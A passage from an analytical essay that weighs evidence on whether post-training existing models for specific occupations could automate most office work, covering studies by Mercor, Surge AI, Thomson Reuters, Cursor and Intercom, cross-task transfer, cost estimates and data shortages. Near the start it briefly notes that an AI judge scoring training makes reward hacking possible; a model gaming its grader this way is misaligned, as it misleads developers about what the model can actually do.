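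Mehta and colleagues split the tasks at random, so the test tasks came from the same shop as the training tasks, with the same products, policies and tools. The test therefore can't show whether the model could learn a new employer's products, policies and tools, as a support worker who changed jobs would have to. An AI judge also applied the scoring guides during training, which makes reward hacking possible. Mehta and colleagues argue that their criteria are specific enough to leave the judge little discretion, which is reasonable but doesn't rule the problem out.

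Mercor avoided the problem of the shared workplace by testing its model in companies that the model hadn't seen in training. Each task takes place inside a simulated company with its own documents, email and chat. Mercor trained Qwen3.5-397B on 1,928 tasks in management consulting, investment banking and corporate law, and the model's pass rate on 480 tasks in the new companies rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. Mercor also tested the model in a very different harness, with code and file tools in place of the office tools, to check that it hadn't merely learned the quirks of the first one. The model kept most of its improvement, although a smaller model trained the same way kept more of its own.

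This is probably the best evidence for (b) from outside programming. The tasks are long, the occupations are well paid, and Mercor released the trained weights and the training script, so others can check its work. But the trained model failed about 349 of the 480 tasks.

A second team at Surge AI, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), trained Qwen3.5-122B for general office work in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. They used 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, web research and the like, and many of the tasks required several services at once. The model passed four of 40 held-out tasks (10.0%) before training and 11 (27.5%) afterwards. With so few tasks, the exact size of the gain depends a good deal on luck.

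Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, has trained models for its own business. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues started from the same model as Mercor, Qwen3.5-397B, and tested every model with the same harness and prompts. Training raised the average score across ten legal tests from 73.3% to 78.4%, just above Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.3%, and the average on two tax tests from 81.9% to 85.1%. The model improved by only two points at classifying legal material, but went from 70.6% to 85.7% on a benchmark of legal work for agents. Qwen's starting scores were already high on most of these tests, so there was less room for improvement than on Mercor's tests.

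Chen and colleagues also asked experts to choose between their model's answers and those of five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8. The experts preferred the trained model in 53% to 62% of comparisons and judged another 10% to 17% to be ties. This is encouraging because a model that had only learned to score well with automatic graders might well have lost. A comparison with a lawyer's answers would be more relevant to the Charter definition.

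On the long simulated tasks, training added between 11 and 18 percentage points. A similar gain would raise Claude Fable 5's automation rate on the Remote Labor Index from 15.8% to around 30%. This is only an illustration, since nobody has tried it and a stronger model may gain more or less. Such a gain would be very valuable to a business but would still leave most of the freelancers' projects undone.

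### Composer and Apex

The largest gain comes from Cursor, which makes a programming editor. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor continued pre-training the model on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning in a copy of the harness its customers use. The model's score on CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor engineers' own working sessions, rose from 36.0% to 61.3%. GPT-5.4 scored 63.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2%.

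CursorBench is closer to ordinary work than most tests. Its requests are short and vague, as requests from colleagues tend to be, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with seven to ten for two well-known public benchmarks. But Cursor wrote the test, ran it, and trained the model on similar problems. Results on public benchmarks are more mixed. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor measured 65.1% for Kimi before training and 73.7% for Composer 2, both in its own harness. Moonshot had reported 73.0% for the original Kimi in a different harness. The training therefore added 8.6 points by Cursor's baseline but only 0.7 by Moonshot's. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line, Composer 2 scored 61.7%, well above both Cursor's figure for Kimi (47.3%) and Moonshot's (50.8%).

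Cursor found that the model's average score rose throughout reinforcement learning, and so did the share of tasks it solved at least once in several attempts. The second increase counts against some researchers' suspicion that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find occasionally. If they were right, that share would have stayed flat while the average rose. Vertical post-training would then fail to extend what models can do, and (b) would be in doubt for any job where the base model never succeeds.

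Continuing the pre-training stretches the definition of vertical post-training. Chen and colleagues did something similar with legal text. It seems fair to allow this under (b), because the starting weights already existed. But a developer who did enough of it would in effect be pre-training a new model, and success would then be evidence for (c), the claim about methods.

Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026. According to Cursor, it starts from the same Kimi weights, and 85% of its computing went into the additional training. *Model Drop*, from the newsletter handyai, gives its score on SWE-bench Multilingual as 79.8%, six points above Composer 2. If the two scores are comparable, the same weights kept improving with more training, which would support (b). This time there is also some outside measurement. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Composer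 2.5 third on its index of coding agents.

The customer service test is the most realistic, but the report on it is much less informative. Intercom sells an agent called Fin that answers questions from other companies' customers, and in 2026 it gave Fin a specialised model, Apex. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* calls Apex "objectively the highest performing, fastest, and cheapest model for customer service". Open Source For You's *Intercom Beats Frontier AI With Open-Weights Post-Training* reported, from the company's figures, that Apex 1.0 resolved 73.1% of customers' issues, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each resolved 71.1%.

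VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6* says the reinforcement learning was based on whether answers had actually solved customers' problems, which is a much better grader than most companies have. The tests were also realistic. Intercom's *Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform* describes six months of trials in production. Fin was then resolving over two million issues a week, so a two-point lead could mean about 55,000 more resolved issues weekly.

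A two-point lead over someone else's model is weak evidence about the effect of training, though. Intercom built Apex on an open-weight model that it didn't name, and without a score for that model, nobody outside the company can tell how much the training added. If the base model was weak, it may have added far more than two points.

Other changes seem to have improved Fin more than Apex did. Anthropic reported that Fin resolved 51% of issues with a general Claude model before any customisation. Fin reported an average of 66% when it launched its third version, before Apex but with five smaller custom models already in use. These figures may cover different customers, so the differences between them are rough, but most of the rise from 51% to 73% seems to have happened before Apex. Some unknown part of the rise must have come from better general models and a better harness.

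The table shows the studies that report results for the same base model before and after training. In each study, the organisation that trained the model also measured the improvement, and no professionals attempted the test tasks for comparison.

| Source | Base model | Work | Before | After | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | GLM 4.6 | Customer support | 25.4% | 36.8% | 150 new tasks at the same simulated shop |
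| Mercor | Qwen3.5-397B | Consulting, banking and law | 16.1% | 27.3% | 480 tasks at different simulated companies |
| Ritchie and colleagues | Qwen3.5-122B | General office work | 10.0% | 27.5% | 40 new tasks of the same kinds |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.5-397B | Law | 73.3% | 78.4% | Average of ten legal tests |
| Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | Programming | 36.0% | 61.3% | Tasks from its own engineers' sessions |

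### Whether training for one job helps with others

Transfer is improvement on tasks the model wasn't trained on. If training a model for insurance claims also made it much better at paralegal work, a developer could cover the economy by training for fairly few occupations. If the training improved only its handling of insurance claims, nearly every occupation would need its own demonstrations, simulated office and grader.

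Ritchie and colleagues trained a model on 363 office tasks and found surprisingly wide transfer. None of the tasks involved programming, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. Its score on Toolathlon, a set of long tasks across many applications, rose from 22.2% to 31.8%.

The training can't have taught the model much about software, so Ritchie and colleagues looked for changes in how it worked. After training, it ran formal tests on its code in 73% of attempts, up from 38%, and its repairs added about a quarter as many lines as before. In one Toolathlon task, the model had to calculate how often clicks on a homepage led to visits to a store. The base model divided clicks by visits and got rates above 100%. It wrote that this was strange but continued anyway. The trained model correctly divided visits by clicks. Checking a result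 and keeping track of a calculation's purpose are useful in almost any job.

Before reinforcement learning began, the model imitated 3,000 attempts at office tasks by a different model, Kimi K2.6, and may have picked up good habits that the office tasks alone would not have taught it. A related paper, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), reports gains on five outside tests after similar training, but notes that explicitly encouraging effort could explain some of the change in how often its model attempted and finished tasks.

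The average also hides some losses. It implies a net gain of about 42 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks, but Ritchie and colleagues count 77 tasks that the base model failed and the trained model passed. If these counts come from the same runs, the trained model must have failed about 35 tasks that the base model had passed. They may come from different runs, because the paper also lists 12 newly passed office tasks when 27.5% of 40 is only 11. Some of the 35 failures are ordinary randomness between attempts, but an employer would still want to know which tasks they were.

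Other studies of large models also found that training on one kind of work improved performance on others. After training in the computer shop, Mehta and colleagues' model improved from 68.7% to 76.1% on a separate test of retail customer service and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon. It also became more consistent, passing 17.6% of Toolathlon tasks on all three attempts, up from 9.3%. Mercor's models got better at Terminal-Bench after training on consulting, banking and law. They didn't improve detectably on two tests of difficult academic questions, which fits the idea that ways of working transfer more than knowledge does.

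Chen and colleagues' legal and tax training improved some of the model's skills outside those fields and weakened others. The model got much better at handling long documents (53.0% to 75.3%) and somewhat better at following instructions (85.6% to 91.4%). It got worse at coding (43.9% to 39.9%) and on a test of factual accuracy (76.2% to 73.7%). Chen and colleagues had aimed only to preserve these outside skills and were surprised that so many improved.

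*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against wide transfer. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in one text environment at a time and tested it in the others. The four environments were an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Training in the household raised the model's success rate there by about 61 percentage points but lowered it from 38.3% to 30.5% in the shop and from 18.0% to 10.0% in the laboratory. Across two versions of the starting model, the success rate in an environment the model hadn't trained in fell in 16 of 18 cases.

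These results are compatible if the variety of the training matters. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on a single kind of task, whereas Ritchie and colleagues trained a much larger one on 27 categories of office work. Liu and colleagues found that training did less damage to other skills when the environment gave the model more to read and required longer plans. When they added irrelevant details to what the model saw, such as the colour of a wall, it usually held up better on other tasks. Realism mattered less than one might expect, since training on the abstract Sokoban puzzle preserved other skills better than training on the realistic household did. This is relevant to anyone deciding whether to pay for an exact simulation of a workplace.

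Size alone can't explain the difference, because some small models transfer well. In *AgentMercury* (2026), training in simulated business environments improved a model with only four billion weights in seven of eight areas of company work that it hadn't practised, but its score in the eighth fell from 9.2% to 5.6%. In *CrossEnv* (2026), small models trained on tasks of up to 14 steps improved at combinations of software they hadn't seen together. The two larger models also improved on tasks of up to 28 steps, while the smallest began to get worse on longer tasks late in training.

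Most of these tests mix occupations together, so they can't show how much training for one occupation improves a model's performance in similar ones. *GraphForge* (2026) is better suited to measuring this because its training tasks cover only 13 of the 44 occupations in GDPval. We can therefore compare the trained model's progress in those 13 with its progress in the other 31. *GraphForge* also checks that none of its 39,201 training files appears in the test. A defender of (b) should want the same comparison for a frontier model, ideally with some occupations unlike any in the training set.

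A developer could also train one model for many occupations together. *WorkGenesis* (2026) generates 20,000 work tasks from 65 occupations in O*NET, the US government's database of jobs. A fairly small model trained on a larger model's attempts at these tasks then outscored the far larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview on GDPval and two other tests of professional work. This suggests that one model can learn many occupations without training for one severely hurting its performance in others. But the small model learned from a better one, so the result doesn't show that the same tasks would improve a frontier model.

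The same worry applies to most of the evidence on transfer. A base model that tests its code in only 38% of attempts has a lot to gain from learning to check its work, but it needs to learn that only once. Frontier models have already had long training on agentic tasks and presumably have more of these habits. In a given occupation, they may instead lack something closer to the knowledge that Bridgewater's investors had but couldn't put into instructions, and there is little reason to expect investment taste to transfer to nursing records. Even in Mehta and colleagues' study, the trained model passed only 13% of Toolathlon's tasks on monitoring computer systems, and the researchers suggest that such weaknesses may need their own training environments. Most likely, a broad round of training helps in nearly every occupation, but many then still need some training of their own.

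### Whether specialised models stay ahead

In 2023, Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a model trained for finance, and the general-purpose GPT-4 soon beat it on several financial tests. That year, Microsoft researchers also used prompting alone to get GPT-4 to outscore Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model, on medical exam questions. Many people concluded that training a model for one field was a waste of money because the next general model would be better.

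Recent specialised models start from stronger general models, so the 2023 cases are an imperfect guide. Bloomberg trained its model from scratch, while Cursor and Thomson Reuters built on Kimi and Qwen, and both companies can repeat the training when a better open model comes out.

A rough estimate from Thomson Reuters' results is that a specialised model would lose its lead in well under a year if nobody retrained it and general models kept improving at their recent speed. Chen and colleagues put their base model roughly level with the frontier models of November 2025. After three months of work, the trained version beat some models released as late as June 2026, so they describe the training as worth up to seven months of general progress. Claude Opus 4.8 was already slightly ahead of the trained version on the overall average, 79.5% to 78.5%, and about level with it on law.

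According to Fin's product page, Intercom's retrained model, Apex 2.0, resolves 8.6% more issues than Apex 1.0 and makes 16.5% fewer unsupported claims, thanks to a stronger base model and new training data. The page doesn't separate the effects of the two, and the stronger base model reflects general progress rather than occupation-specific training. Intercom also says its new model for multi-step requests resolves 15% more issues than Claude Sonnet 5, the best general model it tried. That lead looks larger than the two points Apex 1.0 had over its rivals, though the tasks and the measure are different.

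How Composer compares with general models depends on the test. On the version of CursorBench in use in May 2026, handyai lists Composer 2.5 at 63.2%, GPT-5.5 at 59.2%, and Claude Opus 4.7 at between 61.6% and 64.8%, depending on its effort setting. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% and Composer 2.5 scored 69.3%. So the specialised model kept up with newer general models on the work of Cursor's own engineers, but fell well behind GPT-5.5 on tasks somewhat less similar to that work. All of these models predate GPT-6 Astra.

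Bridgewater's lead may last longer. The firm found GPT-5.4 only marginally more accurate than GPT-5.2 at sorting its documents, although it cost 43% more. General models improve quickly at tasks their developers train them for, but no outside developer has the labels from Bridgewater's investors. A similar lead may last in any job that depends on one firm's preferences. The argument is weaker for occupations such as tax preparation, where the rules are public and the big laboratories are already training models.

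If a specialised model keeps outperforming each new general model in an occupation, general models, as released, still fall short of what training can achieve there. This counts against (a) for that occupation and supports the part of (b) that says training helps. It doesn't establish the rest of (b), because a model can outperform every other model and still be worse than the people who do the job.

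If a specialised model loses its lead over a general one, the cause may be general progress, which would weaken the case for training on each occupation separately. But the general model may also have had occupation-specific post-training, as Astra did for office work. If Astra overtook a specialised model for accountants, the cause might be better pre-training, or OpenAI might have trained it on a few thousand accounting tasks. Only the first would show that a model can do accountants' work well without being trained on accounting tasks.

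The gain from training might also shrink as base models improve, which would be a problem for (b) even if training still helped. There is little sign of this so far. Mercor's training added 10 to 12 points to the scores of both a small model and one more than ten times its size. At Thomson Reuters, training added about five points to the larger model's score on the legal tests and about two and a half to the smaller model's. Neither comparison includes a model as strong as Astra.

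Cursor, which has the best results from training existing weights, says it is training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computing in total. One reason may be that it wants to stop depending on Moonshot's weights. But it also evidently expects a new model to become more capable than the old one would with more training, so in programming, at least, it is betting on (c) over (b).

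## Estimating the cost of training for every occupation

Douglas told Patel that automating office work with existing algorithms would be "so trivially worthwhile" compared with the salaries employers pay for it. He didn't give a figure for the cost, but we can estimate it roughly by multiplying the number of tasks across all occupations by a guess at how many training environments a model needs per task and by the price of an environment, then adding the cost of computing and upkeep.

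### Two illustrative totals

The *Task Statements* file in O*NET, the US government's database of jobs, lists 18,838 tasks. Each belongs to exactly one of roughly 900 occupations, so an average occupation has about 20. These tasks are broad duties, such as investigating an insurance claim, and a model would need many different examples to learn one. Claims for a burst pipe, a burglary and a suspicious fire would each need a separate environment, meaning a single exercise with a grader.

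Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of such an exercise between $200 and $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare. Prices in China look similar. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article about companies that sell training data, reports quotes of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $140 to $430 at seven yuan to the dollar) for a record of one user's actions and about 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) for a complete recording of a piece of work.

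A low case and a high case might then look like this:

- **Low:** 19,000 tasks × 100 environments × $1,000 = $1.9 billion
- **High:** 19,000 tasks × 1,000 environments × $5,000 = $95 billion

The numbers of environments are guesses, so both totals are illustrations and not forecasts.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Compensation of Employees, Received* puts American wages and salaries at $13.4 trillion a year as of May 2026. At that rate, employers pay $1.9 billion every 75 minutes and $95 billion in a little over two and a half days. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives a lower total of about $10.8 trillion because it leaves out overtime pay, the self-employed and most of farming. By either count, the high case costs less than 1% of one year's wages, so Douglas's comparison holds up so far.

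### What an environment really costs

A price of $1,000 is probably too low for difficult professional work. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload*, reported that more than 100 former investment bankers were writing prompts and building financial models for OpenAI at $150 an hour, in a project code-named Mercury. According to The Decoder's *Bloomberg: OpenAI trains AI to take on junior banking tasks*, the bankers came through outside vendors, worked flexible hours and built one financial model a week.

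At $150 an hour, $1,000 buys less than seven hours of a banker's time, which is about how long an expert takes to do the average task in OpenAI's GDPval test once. That leaves no money for writing a grader or checking for mistakes. The high case's $5,000 buys 33 hours, which seems more realistic for a task of that length.

Project Mercury also allows a cross-check. Paying a hundred people $150 an hour to work full time for a year would cost about $31 million, and doing the same for 900 occupations would cost about $28 billion, which falls between the two cases. But this is only the cost of repeating the project, and neither article shows that Mercury produced a model that could replace a junior banker.

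Computing can cost more than the environments. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed that a model attempts each exercise 64 times, as in the training of DeepSeek's R1 model, and produces 500,000 tokens per attempt. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, which was what xAI charged customers for its Grok 4 model:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per training run

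They also assumed that developers use each exercise in five runs, including experiments, at a total cost of $2,400 per exercise. That adds about $4.6 billion to the low case and $46 billion to the high one.

Erdil and colleagues work at Mechanize, which sells training environments, and they made the calculation to argue that laboratories should pay more for environments. They say that if a developer spends $2,400 on computing for an exercise, it makes little sense to save money by buying a bad exercise for $100. In August 2025 they predicted that laboratories would be paying a few thousand dollars per exercise within about a year. Their argument is sensible despite their obvious commercial interest, and it is another reason to take the $5,000 price seriously.

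The estimated computing cost depends heavily on how long the work takes. The Center for AI Safety allowed agents up to $150 of computing per freelance project. If every attempt used the full amount, 64 attempts would cost $9,600, and five training runs would bring the total to $48,000 per exercise. The high case has 19 million exercises, so computing would cost about $912 billion. This is an extreme assumption, because most attempts would cost less and computing prices tend to fall. Still, training on projects that take days could cost far more than buying the projects.

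The exercises also have to run in copies of workplace software. Barber and Denain report prices of around $20,000 for a copy of a website and about $300,000 for a good copy of software as complicated as Slack. Hundreds of exercises can share one copy, and SemiAnalysis says laboratories buy the cheaper copies once and reuse them for later models. If each occupation needed ten copies of its own, the total for all occupations would be about $0.2 billion at the lower price and $2.7 billion at the higher one.

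Some of the material would go out of date. The August 2026 update in O*NET's *What's New?* added emerging tasks for 49 of the 912 occupations for which the database has information from workers and experts. That update followed a survey schedule, so it doesn't measure how fast jobs change. The table assumes that developers replace a fifth of all the material each year and retrain on the replacements.

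| Cost | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | $1.9 billion | $95 billion |
| Computing, at $2,400 per environment | $4.6 billion | $46 billion |
| Ten software copies per occupation | $0.2 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Five years of upkeep | $6.6 billion | $143 billion |
| **Total over five years** | **$13 billion** | **$287 billion** |

The high total is still less than 0.5% of five years' wages. For language models, though, the comparison should use only the 46% of wages that Dingel and Neiman attribute to remote-capable jobs, or about $6.2 trillion a year. If trained models took over 5% of this work and developers charged half of what employers had been paying for it, the developers would collect about $154 billion a year. That would cover the high total in about two years, not counting the cost of running the models.

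$287 billion is a very large sum for any single company to risk. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. A leading laboratory could probably afford the low case now. The high case would need a much richer company, several companies sharing the cost, or enough early success to pay for the rest.

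### The price of trying

The training might not work even at these totals. Mercor's 1,928 exercises in three fields amount to roughly 30 per O*NET task, if each field counts as one occupation, and its trained model still failed nearly three-quarters of the test. Surge AI's 1,000 customer support exercises amount to about 50 per task, and its model failed nearly two-thirds. The low case would give a model only two or three times as much practice as these studies did, which seems very unlikely to be enough to match a professional.

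The high case would provide about 20,000 exercises per occupation, ten times Mercor's total for three fields. That may be enough, but if each occupation needed ten times as many, the environments alone would cost $950 billion, or 7% of a year's wages, which would not be trivial.

Transfer between tasks could reduce the number. The government's catalogue assigns every task to a single occupation, so writing reports or scheduling meetings may appear in it many times in slightly different words. A model trained to write an accountant's reports wouldn't need to start again to write an engineer's. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes Chetan Rane, who runs environment products at Scale AI, as saying there is proof of some generalisation "but there are fundamental limitations". Rane's company sells environments, so he has an interest in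 saying this, but the mixed results on transfer so far give him some support.

Training a model for a rare occupation is a poor investment in the high case. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only 310 farm labour contractors, who together earn about $18 million a year. Building 1,000 environments for each of twenty tasks would cost $100 million at $5,000 per environment. But the Charter's threshold is "most" economically valuable work, so a developer could skip the rare occupations and start with those that have the highest total wages.

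### If every employer needs its own training

All of these figures assume that a developer trains a model for an occupation once and then sells it to everyone. This assumption affects the estimates more than any of the prices do. If a claims model trained at one insurer works only moderately well at another because their policies, software and habits differ, someone has to train it again.

In claims handling, the industry as a whole could afford that more easily than a single insurer could. Environments for the occupation's 20 tasks would cost $2 million in the low case and $100 million in the high case. The country's 324,230 claims adjusters, examiners and investigators earn about $26 billion a year, so either amount is small for the industry. An insurer with 500 handlers pays them about $40 million a year. It might be willing to spend $2 million, but $100 million would be two and a half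 years' wages. An insurer with ten handlers pays them about $800,000 a year, so even the low case would cost it two and a half years' wages.

For the whole economy, we assume 10,000 large employers, each with 50 occupations and therefore about 1,000 tasks. The next table includes only the cost of buying environments.

| Who needs training | Low case | High case | Share of one year's US wages |
|---|---|---|---|
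| One shared round for everybody | $1.9 billion | $95 billion | 0.01% to 0.7% |
| A shared round, plus a tenth as many environments per task for each employer | $102 billion | $5.1 trillion | 0.8% to 38% |
| A full round for each employer | $1 trillion | $50 trillion | 7% to 370% |

No one would pay the high-case cost in the last row. Employers would train models for a few large departments and leave the rest of the work to people. Even in the middle row, where nine-tenths of the learning carries over, training can cost more than a third of the national wage bill. Counting only 10,000 employers would also leave out most small businesses.

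Employer-specific training might be much cheaper than this if a model already knew the occupation and needed only local details, many of which could go into its instructions. The computing for a small model can also be cheap. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* prices training on o4-mini at $100 per hour, so a 100-hour run would cost $10,000. But OpenAI is closing that service, and the training environments would probably cost more than the computing, because the people who understand a firm's work well enough to help build them are already busy doing that work.

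Companies that sell data expect employers to want this. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that Mercor is worth $20 billion and is extending its services from AI laboratories to ordinary businesses. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, believes that "every job in the economy" will need its own reliable agent. If he means every occupation, the first row may apply. If he means every job at every employer, the cost to his customers will be large.

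### Why money may not be the limit

Laboratories and investors are already putting large sums into this market. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that American data companies sell about $500 million worth of data to Chinese laboratories alone. Huxiu reports that UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was negotiating to raise about $300 million.

The supply of good people to make and check the data is harder to scale up. At $150 an hour, the high case's $95 billion would pay for about 630 million hours of expert work, or roughly 300,000 people working full time for a year. The low case would need about 6,000. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't very hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. A laboratory researcher worried that contractors would secretly use a language model to do the work. According to Huxiu, laboratories now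 test how much each batch of data improves a model, and blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be poor.

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, divides data shortages into three types. In a shortage of quantity, a developer needs more of a kind of data it already has. For example, a model that has practised bookkeeping on the accounts of 50 small companies might only need the accounts of 500 more. In a shortage of quality, the data covers the right skills but demonstrates them badly. Contracts are easy to find, but a model learning to be a commercial lawyer needs well-drafted ones, with the reasons for each change.

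A shortage of coverage means that the data doesn't contain the necessary skill at all. In Forethought's example, which would apply to a junior banker, a developer might have thousands of finished spreadsheets but no record of anyone building one step by step. Spending money solves the bookkeeping problem most directly. It can also solve the banker's problem once someone notices what is missing, but that may not happen until the model fails at work.

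#### Know-how that nobody wrote down

An experienced claims handler may know that one builder's estimates are always 20% too high, or that a certain kind of customer says "fine" just before making a formal complaint. She has never written this down and might not mention it in an interview. A screen recording would show her cutting the builder's estimate, but not why.

Forethought suggests recording people at work on a large scale. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in it. Paying each of them an extra average wage for those months would cost about $23 million per occupation, or $21 billion for 900 occupations, which isn't much. But the proposal is for future AI that learns as efficiently as a person. Forethought also concedes that skills specific to one role would take longer, because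 the AI would have to shadow the one human who has them.

#### Results that take months to arrive

A recruiter finds out whether she chose well perhaps a year after the new employee starts. A model being trained to recruit can make 10,000 choices in an afternoon, but the results take just as long to arrive. Douglas told Patel something similar about biology, where progress depends partly on how fast cells grow. He thought that in many fields developers could run enough attempts in parallel to make up for the delay.

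Running attempts in parallel produces more results per round, but it doesn't shorten each round. If training took 20 rounds and each needed six months of waiting, it would last ten years. The recruiter's old files would help because they already include outcomes, but only for the people she hired. A model that chose differently from her would often choose an applicant she had rejected, and the files can't show how that applicant would have done.

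#### Records that firms won't share

Many of the best records are private. Forethought observes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. A firm that shared its records might help train the AI its competitors use. Forethought suggests that an AI company could either pay more for the records than the firm could earn by keeping them secret, or train a separate model on them for that firm's use alone.

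The second answer seems more realistic, and Forethought also finds it more convincing, but it brings back the problem of training separately for each employer. Forethought accepts that learning would be slower than if firms pooled their data. Based on the employer estimates, separate training could also be vastly more expensive. If buyers also demanded exclusive environments, those would cost four to five times the normal price, according to two founders Barber and Denain spoke to.

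Firms also have to trust whoever handles their records. Huxiu reports that Mercor leaked four terabytes of data, that it faces a class action, and that Meta suspended work with it. A hospital or law firm might reasonably refuse to share its records after that, at any price. Forethought expects competition to reduce such reluctance, because once one company in an industry has adopted AI, the others will find it hard not to.

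#### Work that changes afterwards

An insurer might introduce a new policy the week after training ends, or a court might reinterpret an old one. A person in the job would usually only need to read a memo about the change, but for a model, someone has to notice the change, build new exercises, retrain the model and test it again. The upkeep line in the estimate covers the cost of new environments but not this delay.

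### What Forethought concedes to claim (c)

Forethought considers the objection that AI would need millions of recordings of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It agrees that today's algorithms need a lot of data, and that automating the full economy with them would take a huge amount. The Charter requires automating only most of the economy, but that would still take a lot of data.

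At Chinese market prices of about $1,400 per complete work recording, one million recordings for each of 900 occupations would cost roughly $1.3 trillion, nearly a tenth of a year's American wages. Collecting "millions" per occupation would cost several times that. Some occupations also have too few workers to supply a million recordings quickly at any price. If the 310 farm labour contractors each produced one recording every working day, they would need about 13 years to make a million.

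Forethought avoids the objection because it expects algorithms to improve. It forecasts that AI will first become good enough at AI research to speed it up dramatically, and will then discover a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. Developers could then collect the remaining data in months, and AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year. Forethought also warns that data shortages could significantly delay the first step, because reinforcement learning still seems to generalise fairly poorly.

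So Forethought leaves claim (c), that existing methods would suffice with enough data, open in principle. It doesn't argue that today's methods would fail if someone somehow gathered all the data, but it doesn't expect anyone to automate the economy that way. If its forecast came true, that wouldn't support (c), because the successful method would be one that nobody has invented yet.

This is a problem for Douglas's worst case, in which algorithmic progress stalls and developers automate office work anyway by collecting data. If progress stalls, developers will not have the efficient algorithm that Forethought's answer to the objection depends on. A defender of (c) would then have to show that thousands of exercises per occupation are enough to match a professional, or find a way to collect millions of recordings. Training on thousands of exercises would be cheap compared with wages if one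 round of training served every employer, and somebody could test whether it is enough for a single occupation for about $100 million.

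## Checking whether advance training can replace learning on the job

Vertical post-training ends before the model starts work, and the model's weights then stay fixed, whereas a person hired for the same job keeps improving for months or years. Dwarkesh Patel thinks this difference defeats the case Douglas and Bricken made on his podcast for automating office work one task at a time. Patel (2025) wrote in an essay the following month that if AI progress stopped completely, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away.

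Patel's evidence came from running the podcast. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips for social media and help him write essays. These short, text-only tasks ought to suit a language model, but he rated the models five out of ten at them. The bigger problem for him was that they did not improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about what the audience liked and what excited him, without anyone having to build a training environment for each part of their job.

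Patel compared prompting a model to teaching the saxophone through notes. A student tries once, makes a mistake and goes home. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and a new student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. He thinks no student will play well just from reading the notes, however good they become.

Models do improve within a session. After Patel rewrote the first few paragraphs a model had drafted for an essay, the model adapted to his style and its later suggestions became good, but it lost this adaptation when the session ended.

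The 25% is a guess, and it refers to jobs that disappear, which aren't quite the same as work that AI could do. Still, it is far below the 50% that even the easiest reading of the Charter definition requires, so anyone defending (b) or (c) needs to answer it. Patel was more optimistic about the longer run, giving even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as quickly and easily as a person does.

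### Patel's dilemma

Six months later, Patel (2025) restated the objection as a dilemma in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Developers were buying environments that teach models to browse the web or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, because they could pick up Excel at work as people do, and that AGI isn't near if models won't soon be able to learn this way.

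Patel's best example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher said this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel replied that each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and has many other small tasks like this one. He argued that nobody would pay for a training pipeline for each task, and that a human assistant doesn't need one.

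The first half of the dilemma is too strong. People can learn on the job, but we still send doctors to medical school because learning everything from patients would be slow and dangerous. A developer that expected models to be able to learn on the job three years from now might also reasonably buy Excel training today if it paid for itself within a year.

The second half depends on what AGI means. Patel meant something like completely automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs. A model that learned nothing after release could still meet the Charter definition if most paid work consisted of things it could learn before release. Patel also denies that work is like this, writing that you can't automate even a single job with a predefined set of skills because every day brings a hundred small judgements that depend on local context. That also seems too strong, and in 2026 he acknowledged that some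 jobs, such as travel agents', had been predictable enough to automate long before modern AI. That leaves the empirical question of how much work depends on things a worker can learn only after being hired.

### The replies

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the missing ability is a major obstacle. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been more optimistic in August 2025.

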